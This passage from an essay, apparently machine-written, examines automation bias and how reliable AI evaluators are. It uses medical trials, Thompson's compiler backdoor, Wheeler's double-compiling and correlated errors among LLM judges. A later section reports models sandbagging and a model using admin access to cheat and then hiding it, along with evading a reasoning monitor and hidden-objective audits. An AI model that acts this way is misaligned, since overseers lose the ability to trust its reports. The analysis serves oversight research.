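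Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. They showed a suggested rating with each mammogram and said it came from an AI system, but they had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

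*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the whole image, while the manager had only a summary. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

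The fall from about 80 percent to 20 percent overstates the harm, though, because it compares wrong advice with right advice, and right advice probably helped. Suppose inexperienced radiologists working alone would rate 65 percent of mammograms correctly. If they responded to suggestions as they did in the experiment, a system that was right 95 percent of the time would raise their accuracy to about 77 percent. A system would make them worse only if it was right less than about 75 percent of the time. People can therefore be badly biased towards a machine and still get better results with it. But a second signature is meant to catch the machine's errors, and these radiologists added least when the machine was wrong.

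Experience may help more in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times. This comparison is fairer because it includes unaided readings, but nine readers are too few to establish that the AI's errors don't affect experts.

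### Language models that explain themselves

An AI evaluator today is more likely to give the manager several paragraphs of argument than a number. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language could make automation bias more likely, although the studies it covers did not test this directly.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others. The trial had no group without AI,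 so it measures the effect of bad advice but not whether having advice helps overall. The result still suggests that training alone will not solve the problem of automation bias.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues at Harvard Business School and elsewhere tested the effect of explanations in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024). In a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations, 72 expert and 156 non-expert volunteers screened 48 entries to a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written rationale. On criteria that called for personal judgment, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

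A later analysis of the same experiment judged the quality of the screening using in-depth expert assessments. Both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. The rationales had made people agree more without making them more accurate. This matters for the manager because a well-written explanation seems most likely to sway her on questions that fixed rules cannot settle, such as whether the trial model hid something.

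Mouse-tracking data suggested that people who spent longer on the AI's reasons for failing an entry on objective criteria overrode the AI more often. An explanation may help readers who check it against the entry but mislead those who read only the explanation.

Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so following their verdicts does less harm. But reviewers also get less practice at finding mistakes, and the ones that remain are probably harder to see.

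### When people should overrule the machine

People sometimes correct machines. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-protection hotline see a computer-generated risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not come from the score.

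In other cases, people would have done better to follow the machine. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10 percent did better. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so many of the doctors with access to it had a better answer available and did not use it.

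The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two usually helped when people outperformed the AI system, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI system outperformed people.

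In one of the experiments, people identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly and the AI system 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI system 73 percent, and the combination 69 percent. The people who knew birds could tell when the machine was wrong, but the people reading hotel reviews could not, so many of their corrections were mistakes.

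If accuracy on ordinary cases were the only aim, a company could reasonably remove its manager once its AI evaluator became more accurate than she was. But a rule on self-improvement requires human approval partly because the AI might have a reason to mislead, and because a mistake might corrupt the system that makes the next evaluation. Neither risk was present in these experiments on diagnosis. The meta-analysis is better read as an argument for giving the manager some evidence of her own, as the hotline staff had, so that her disagreements with the evaluator are informative.

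### Measuring whether a reviewer would catch an error

A reviewer's record of agreeing with a machine is ambiguous, as was the FCC's record of agreeing with its administrator. Suppose an evaluator is right about 98 of every 100 changes. A manager who rubber-stamps its recommendations agrees with it every time. A careful manager who catches three out of four errors, and never rejects a correct recommendation, agrees with it 98.5 percent of the time. Over 200 changes, the two managers would differ on three decisions. If the evaluator were right 99.9 percent of the time, it could take years for their decisions to differ at all.

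Low agreement with the AI's recommendations isn't good evidence of care either. A manager who accepted or rejected each one by tossing a coin would look very independent and would catch about half the errors.

A company therefore needs to measure separately how often the manager accepts the evaluator's verdict when it is right and how often she accepts it when it is wrong. It can estimate both only if it knows the correct answer in some cases. Airport security agencies do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. If the company tests the manager with altered summaries, it should include false alarms as well as hidden failures.

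The company would need to plant more than a handful of errors, because a reviewer who caught 15 of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. It should also keep planted errors rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 30 percent of the later cases, so they may have been more alert than doctors would be with a system that is nearly always right.

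*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion, but a trainee might have made the same mistake alone. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a design that helps show whether the AI changed a reader's answer. Their radiologists read the mammograms without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later, when they would have forgotten most of the images. A company could similarly ask a second manager to judge some changes without seeing the evaluator's verdict.

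Planted errors measure only her attention to what she receives, not what the chain of assessment lost on the way.

### Remedies and their measured effects

One possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Those who recorded their verdict first were less likely to agree with the AI system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not lengthen the task. When they disagreed with the system, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing first seems to have made them more attached to their own answers without making them better at judging the machine's.

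*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported more encouraging results. Its 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it and some had to request it. Taken together, these requirements reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets its reviewers choose their own software may end up without those designs.

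In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) build the idea into a tool for evaluating documents. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. The paper does not report whether this improves decisions. For the manager, the main benefit may be that it provides evidence of independent thought, as the dated note of her provisional view does.

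Requiring written reasons has worked well in at least one setting without AI. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with 248 clinicians in American primary care, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for infections that antibiotics cannot treat. In some practices, doctors who did so had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23 to 5 percent of visits in those practices and from 24 to 13 percent in the comparison group, so the requirement probably accounts for about 7 points of the 18-point drop.

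These doctors had to justify prescribing, and could avoid that work by not prescribing. Many companies do the reverse with AI, asking for reasons only when someone overrides it, which makes it easier to agree. The manager should have to justify approval, but this would probably have little effect if she could paste in the evaluator's reasons.

Limits on volume have the weakest direct evidence, though the case for them seems obvious after Cigna. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 10 percent of scans at normal speed and nearly 27 percent at double speed. This was a pilot study without AI, but the effect was large. American law already limits laboratory staff who check cervical smears for cancer to 100 slides a day. A limit gives reviewers time to think but doesn't ensure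 that they use it. Dratsch's radiologists had only 50 mammograms to read, and most still followed the wrong suggestions.

If the manager can examine only part of the evidence, it matters which part. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and rigour. The researchers then looked for the aspects on which a human opinion would most improve a prediction of the paper's final score. Human opinions on three of the ten, together with the AI's scores, predicted it almost as well as human opinions on all ten.

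The rule favours aspects where human judgments vary in ways the AI's scores don't track, and where that variation affects the outcome. If an AI is always too generous by the same amount, correcting that needs little human attention because a simple adjustment is enough, but an AI that gives nearly every paper the same score for rigour needs a lot. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the AI and people disagreed, worked substantially worse.

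Under this rule, the manager might spend her afternoon on concealment and leave the refusal rates to the evaluator. But Tan's team did not test the rule on working reviewers. They used a language model to extract human opinions from old reviews, which probably made the predictions look better than they would be in practice. The rule also requires past cases in which people judged every aspect. A company that has never had people check its evaluator's verdicts on concealment has no such cases, so it could not use the rule to decide whether the manager needs to check those verdicts.

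## Checkers no one has verified: Thompson's compiler and AI systems that grade AI systems

A company whose staff have never checked its AI evaluator's verdicts could use another AI system to check them. That would cost much less than paying people to read transcripts, but nobody would have verified the second system either. Programmers have had the same problem with compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

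### A fault that does not appear in the code

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, in 1984. He showed how to hide a fault in a compiler so that nobody could find it by reading the compiler's code.

People write a program as source code, and a compiler turns it into an executable, which the computer runs. Thompson's C compiler was itself written in C, so he needed the existing version to compile each new one.

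A compiler can pass on information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example was a new symbol for the vertical tab character. At first he had to put the character's number, 11, in the source code, because the old compiler did not recognise the symbol. Once he had compiled that version, he could replace the number with the symbol. The source code no longer contained the 11, but the executable did, and so would every later version of it.

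Thompson added lines that made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and compile it wrongly, so that it accepted both the correct password and another that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed these lines, so he added more, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both additions into the new executable. After compiling this version once, he could delete everything he had added from the source code. A programmer could then read every line of it, find nothing wrong, recompile it and get another compromised compiler.

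*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, which the group could have used to inspect the executable.

Something similar could happen with AI evaluators, even without an attacker. Suppose an evaluator tends not to notice when a model leaves its failures out of a report. The company adopts the changes that score best, so over time it favours models that omit their failures. It then uses the newest model as its next evaluator, which may overlook the same omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe the first half of this process in medicine, where a team that picks versions by an AI evaluator's score favours those with errors the evaluator misses, and the score can keep rising while clinical performance stalls or declines.

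The comparison is imperfect because Thompson's lines of code copied themselves exactly, whereas an evaluator's weakness might fade or disappear in the next model. But a company that relied only on its evaluators' scores would have trouble telling whether that had happened.

### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Suppose an auditor suspects a compiler, A, and has its source code. In the simplest case, where A compiled itself, she takes three steps:

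1. She compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T.
2. She uses the resulting program to compile A's source code again.
3. She compares this second result, bit for bit, with the executable of A that she suspects.

The program from the first step will not look like A, because T translated it, but it should behave like A, since both came from the same source code. Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same input, so the second step should reproduce A exactly. If A contains Thompson's additions, the second step's output will differ from A, because A was not used in either step.

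Wheeler proved formally that the method works under certain assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate fault and GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use. The main assumptions are:

- T, the comparison tool and the computers involved contain nothing that would affect this particular test;
- T interprets the language as A's source code requires;
- the compiler that A's source code describes always gives the same output for the same input;
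- the auditor controls everything else that affects the output, such as settings, libraries and timestamps.

Even then, a match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code. If the source code itself contained a malicious instruction, the executable would contain it too and the comparison would succeed. Somebody still has to read the source code, which is much easier than reading an executable.

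The first assumption is the hardest to establish. Wheeler relies on the difficulty of subverting two unrelated compilers. He does not require proof that T is free of faults, and T may even be malicious in ways that do not affect the test. An auditor can make subversion harder still by choosing a T that A has never compiled, or one finished long before A existed.

Wheeler also had to answer an objection based on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s. They had several programmers write the same program separately and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler replied that he was looking for a compiler that secretly reproduces an attack, which takes clever programming that two teams are extremely unlikely to duplicate by accident. He conceded that his method would not detect an honest mistake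 that both compilers made in translating the source code.

A second checker can therefore be very good at exposing sabotage but much worse at exposing ordinary mistakes. A company that uses AI evaluators has to worry about both, because an evaluator might favour the trial model for some hidden reason or might just miss a problem.

Wheeler's other assumptions also fit AI evaluators badly. A neural network has no source code in the relevant sense, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read those to see what the network ought to do. AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the bit-for-bit comparison, because two of them can agree that a transcript is harmless and both be wrong.

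### A fuel gauge that checks itself

Philosophers have a more general version of the problem. In "Epistemic Circularity" (1986), William Alston argued that nobody can show without circular reasoning that sense perception is reliable, because any such argument relies on perception at some point.

Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000). A driver, Roxanne, trusts her fuel gauge but has never checked it. She sees that it reads "full", concludes the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes the gauge is very reliable. Her reasoning is clearly flawed, because she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. Stewart Cohen argued in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002) that this problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable.

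Alston did not conclude that people should stop trusting their eyes. He thought a circular argument could justify trust in a source if the source was in fact reliable. But he accepted that such an argument could not help anyone choose between sources, because someone who believed in crystal balls could argue the same way.

Roxanne can check her gauge more easily than Alston's perceiver can check perception, because she can put a dipstick in the tank. A company can likewise check its AI evaluator by having people read some of the transcripts. A second AI evaluator could also provide a check, but only if it tends to go wrong in different cases from the first; otherwise it is more like a second gauge connected to the same faulty sensor.

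### How much a second checker adds

Suppose an AI evaluator misses 10 percent of the faults in a trial model, and the company adds another evaluator that also misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 1 percent of the faults (10 percent of 10 percent).

If the misses are correlated, the share of faults that both evaluators miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each evaluator's miss rate and *r* is the correlation. With a miss rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. The second evaluator catches fewer than half of the faults that the first one missed. A company that assumed the misses were independent would underestimate the faults it had missed by a factor of more than five.

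Adding evaluators helps only up to a point if they share a blind spot, a fault that they all miss for the same reason. Suppose 4 percent of faults are invisible to every available evaluator, and each evaluator independently misses 6.25 percent of the rest, for a total of 10 percent. Two evaluators together miss about 4.4 percent of faults, three miss about 4.02 percent, and a hundred would still miss 4 percent.

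The company would see no sign of this in the results, because all hundred evaluators would miss the faults in the blind spot and report that nothing was wrong.

### The same mistakes in different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

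Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for how often accurate models agree because they are usually right.

They also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the graded models' accuracy did not fully explain this. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent for one of Meta's Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

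These models are old, but two papers from 2026 tested newer ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' majority vote was right on 72 percent of 1,000 items. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, it would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

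Kohli summarises this with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* evaluators have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. By the same measure, human annotators were not fully independent either, but they were much closer to it than the models.

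Some of these errors may not be real, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. A model that sided with a large minority of the annotators counted as wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used a task closer to grading transcripts. Each evaluator picked the better of two answers to a prompt. The table gives results for 400 pairs.

| Evaluators | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent evaluators | Accuracy of majority vote |
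| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The five small models, the three Gemini models and the other three | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent evaluators would have. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly worse than their average individual accuracy of 71 percent.

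The correlation of 0.56 may be somewhat too high. If a few of the reference answers are wrong, accurate evaluators will all disagree with them and appear to share a mistake. When models disagree with the reference on only 8 percent of pairs, a few wrong references could account for a large part of those disagreements. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 percent of the reference answers at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but they tested this on weaker models, which made many more errors of their own. Even so, a company would be unwise to assume that evaluators from three developers are independent.

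Shared blind spots are easier to recognise in particular kinds of fault. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe research on clinical notes in which eight designs of AI evaluator were good at detecting added or altered facts, but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In another evaluation, of medical advice for children, AI evaluators passed at least 89 percent of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. The finding about omissions is especially worrying for the manager who has to approve an AI-designed change, because one of her main questions is whether the trial model left something out.

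### Models that grade their own work

An evaluator might also favour a model because it recognises the model as itself or a related model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that work with images as well as text and found that all of them favoured their own output to some extent. In the Qwen family, evaluators also favoured related models in nine of 12 pairings.

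A model that scores its own answers highly is not necessarily biased, since its answers may be good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for this by having several models rank the same set of answers to medical questions. It then compares the rank each answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from the others.

Anthropic often uses Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models, so in April 2026, for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, it tested whether its models grade Claude more leniently. It gave them transcripts in which a weaker model sometimes did something unacceptable, such as misleading a user or giving itself extra permissions, and told them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told the model was Claude. The difference was less than 0.2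 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.6. It was less than 0.1 points for an early version of Mythos Preview, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that the name on a transcript hardly affects these evaluators. But Anthropic deliberately used transcripts that none of the tested models had written, so the experiment did not measure whether an evaluator is more lenient when it recognises its own style. It also could not detect a shared blind spot, because an evaluator that overlooks a missing fact will overlook it whoever it thinks wrote the transcript.

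An evaluator can also be biased against models like itself. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) used a Gemini model to grade how far eight Gemini models flattered their users. The evaluator was harsher on models of its own generation by about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. A model from another company, DeepSeek, graded some of the same answers more leniently. The human check on these grades was weak because the five people who did it included Keough and three members of his family.

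Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem than shared mistakes, at least in the newest models. Developers can measure favouritism fairly easily and reduce it by hiding the model's name. Shared mistakes are harder to deal with, and they may also distort assessments of a model's abilities. Kim and colleagues found that AI evaluators overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because an evaluator that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as incorrect. A company that uses its current model to grade a more capable successor could therefore underestimate the successor's dangerous abilities.

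### Models that recognise a test

Thompson's compiler behaved normally except when it recognised the login program or its own source code. Tests on any other program would have found nothing wrong. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, and then even a perfect evaluator, human or AI, would find nothing wrong in the test transcripts.

Developers treat this as a practical concern. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, perhaps to avoid the extra safeguards that a high score would bring. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them all, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it scored as suspicious. Most had other explanations. In several, Mythos Preview had found a way to cheat but did not use it.

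In one test, Mythos Preview had to predict some data. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and built several solutions from them. It then submitted a less accurate one, writing that a nearly perfect score might look like cheating if a person reviewed it. It had also found a comment in the test's code about observing whether models would do this, and wrote, "It's a capability evaluation." Anthropic did not regard this as typical sandbagging, because the model apparently aimed to hide the cheating, not to appear less capable. But Anthropic called the overall pattern concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier models.

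The researcher found this case because Mythos Preview had written down its reasoning and Sonnet 4.6 had flagged it. Anthropic did not report that anyone read a sample of the other 980, so the result is weak evidence about what Sonnet 4.6 missed.

A model's written reasoning does not always show what it is doing. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers told models to carry out a harmful task secretly alongside an ordinary one, while a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 read the transcript, including the model's reasoning. Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected in roughly 4 to 5 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent or less for Opus 4.6. When given more time to reason, the older models tended to mention the secret task and the monitor caught them, whereas Mythos Preview mostly left it out of its written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers have therefore also looked inside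 the network for signs that a model detects a test but doesn't mention it in writing, and have tried suppressing those signals to see how its behaviour changes.

Models can also claim to recognise a test when they don't, as Anthropic learned later in 2026 from Mythos 5, which repeatedly claimed during the break-ins that its surroundings were simulated. An AI evaluator that searches transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" will therefore miss some models that recognise tests, and may excuse others that only claim to.

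### What a human-checked sample can establish

The most direct way to avoid this circularity is for people to check some of the evaluator's verdicts themselves. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. An evaluator that was wrong 1 percent of the time would get this result only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

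This holds only for cases like the 300 people checked. The figure also combines false alarms and missed faults, although missed faults matter far more here. Suppose 20 of the trial model's 4,000 transcripts contain dangerous behaviour. A random sample of 300 would include one or two of these on average, and none about 21 percent of the time. In that case, an evaluator that passed every transcript would make no errors on the sample. To show that the evaluator misses less than about 1 percent of dangerous transcripts, people would need to check its verdicts on about 300 transcripts they already knew were dangerous.

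Statistical methods can reduce this work, but not by much. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an evaluator is no more capable than the model it grades, correcting for its biases can at most halve the number of human-checked cases needed. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small human-checked sample to identify the mistakes evaluators share, then choosing a voting rule to suit. When they tried this on eight new datasets, with 100 human-checked examples for each, the method chose an ordinary majority vote every time. The sample seems more useful for measuring how unreliable a panel of evaluators is than for correcting its errors.

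People can also be wrong, or disagree for good reasons. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations but often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. On questions like these, the company can check whether the evaluator's judgments fall within the range of human opinion, but not whether they are correct.

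### Models with planted faults

Few companies have 300 dangerous transcripts, so some researchers create the faults they need. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. That goal makes the study especially relevant to AI evaluators. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

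The experiment shows that skilled people can find a hidden goal if they have enough access, which probably matters a great deal. Most AI evaluators that grade transcripts are in the fourth team's position or a worse one, because they cannot ask the model further questions. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea by using models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing techniques.

A company could test its whole chain of assessment in the same way, by training some versions of the trial model with known faults, mixing them with ordinary versions, and seeing which ones the evaluator caught. Unlike an altered summary, which tests only the manager's attention, a faulty model also tests the scanner, the grader and the analyst. The company would need more than a handful of faulty models, just as it would need more than a handful of planted errors to test the manager.

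Planted faults are limited to those somebody thought of. They may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the extra training that creates them can leave traces or make the behaviour unusually consistent. If an AI system designs the faults, it may leave out the kinds it would not notice itself. Catching every planted fault shows that an evaluator can detect those kinds of fault, which is much more than most companies know about their evaluators, but it does not rule out other kinds.

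### Outside evaluators and weaker overseers

An evaluator from another developer is the closest equivalent to Wheeler's second compiler. If a company's models had acquired a tendency to protect one another, a rival's model would probably not share it. But an outside evaluator offers much less protection against unintentional errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

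Models with different names may also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Wheeler warned about this problem with compilers, so he wanted a second compiler that the first had never compiled. A company could ask a supplier whether the evaluator had learned from the outputs of the model under review, but it would have trouble checking the answer.

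Smaller models' errors are more independent, having a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models in the same study. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so votes that included them did no better than the three strongest models. They might be more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. However, if the analyst read every transcript on which a small model disagreed with a strong one, he would probably have to read more than 1,000 of the 4,000.

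Some researchers hope to use weaker systems to oversee stronger ones in a chain. People check a model they can understand well enough to trust, that model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker and a stronger player and measured ability with Elo, the chess rating system. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player is expected to score about 91 percent.

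At a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, in which the overseer judges between opposing arguments. The estimate was 13.5 percent for Mafia, a game about finding hidden traitors, 10.0 percent for a game about finding deliberate flaws in code, and 9.4 percent for a war game. The rates fell further as the gap widened. The code game is probably the closest of the four to reviewing an AI-designed change.

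The games used models that are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. The differences between the games are probably more informative, since they suggest that a company could improve its chances by making the stronger system argue against an opponent. It could also make each step smaller, but then it would need more steps. If each of five steps works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, all five will work only 59 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated how many steps give the best chance in each game, but a company would need to know its own success rate at every step to do the same. It could measure the early steps against cases that people had checked, but once people can no longer tell whether a verdict is right, it would have to rely on planted faults or on the systems it was trying to verify.

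## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they would judge one approval

Companies have to approve or reject changes long before anyone has established how reliable their AI evaluators are. A hypothetical approval with fixed facts makes it easier to compare what the earlier cases would require.

An AI system proposes a change to how its developer trains that system's successor. AI evaluators from the same developer run 4,000 tests on a trial model, grade the results and write a 60-page report that recommends adopting the change. Company rules give the decision to an officer, who has two hours to make it and is held responsible for it. She knows the field, but reading the whole report takes her the full two hours and leaves no time to open a test transcript. She finds nothing in the report that worries her and signs. Nobody has read a test transcript, compared the evaluators' verdicts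 with human ones or argued against the change.

She is more careful than someone who rubber-stamps, but in a worse position than the manager in the earlier examples, whose analyst had read 40 transcripts. Her two hours come to 1.8 seconds for each of the 4,000 tests, not much more than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. The comparison is a little unfair, since the doctors were deciding 300,000 separate claims and she is deciding one question. If she had ignored the report and read transcripts at fifteen minutes each, she would have finished eight. With 20 dangerous transcripts among the 4,000, she would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one.

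### How each rule would treat her signature

Few of these rules would bind her as law, so the table applies their reasoning to her case.

| Case or rule | What it asks | How her approval fares | Added fact that would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Morgan* (1936) | Did the person who decided consider the evidence? | Probably passes, if AI evaluators may sift evidence as staff do | She signed without opening the report |
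| *Morgan* (1938) | Could opponents challenge the draft findings first? | Fails | A critic saw the report and she answered the objections |
| *Carltona* (1943) | Does someone in office answer for the decision? | Passes | The law required a more senior person to decide personally |
| *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) | Does the advice need the decision-maker's agreement? | Passes | The change took effect unless she objected, and nobody had reviewed it |
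| *Cojocaru* (2013) | Would a reasonable observer be convinced that the signer had not thought independently? | Passes, if she gets the presumption that judges get | She could not explain the reasons she had signed |
| Colombia's ChatGPT ruling (2024) | Did the judge reason to a decision before consulting AI? | Probably fails | She recorded a view, based on other evidence, before opening the report |
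| Quebec's arbitration ruling (2026) | Did the arbitrator review what the AI supplied? | Probably fails | She checked a sample of the findings against transcripts |
| *Pintarich* (2018) | Did a person reach a conclusion? | Passes | Software issued the approval once the score passed a mark |
| SCHUFA (2023) | Does the outcome almost always follow the score? | One approval cannot settle this | She had adopted 98 of the last 100 changes the evaluators recommended |
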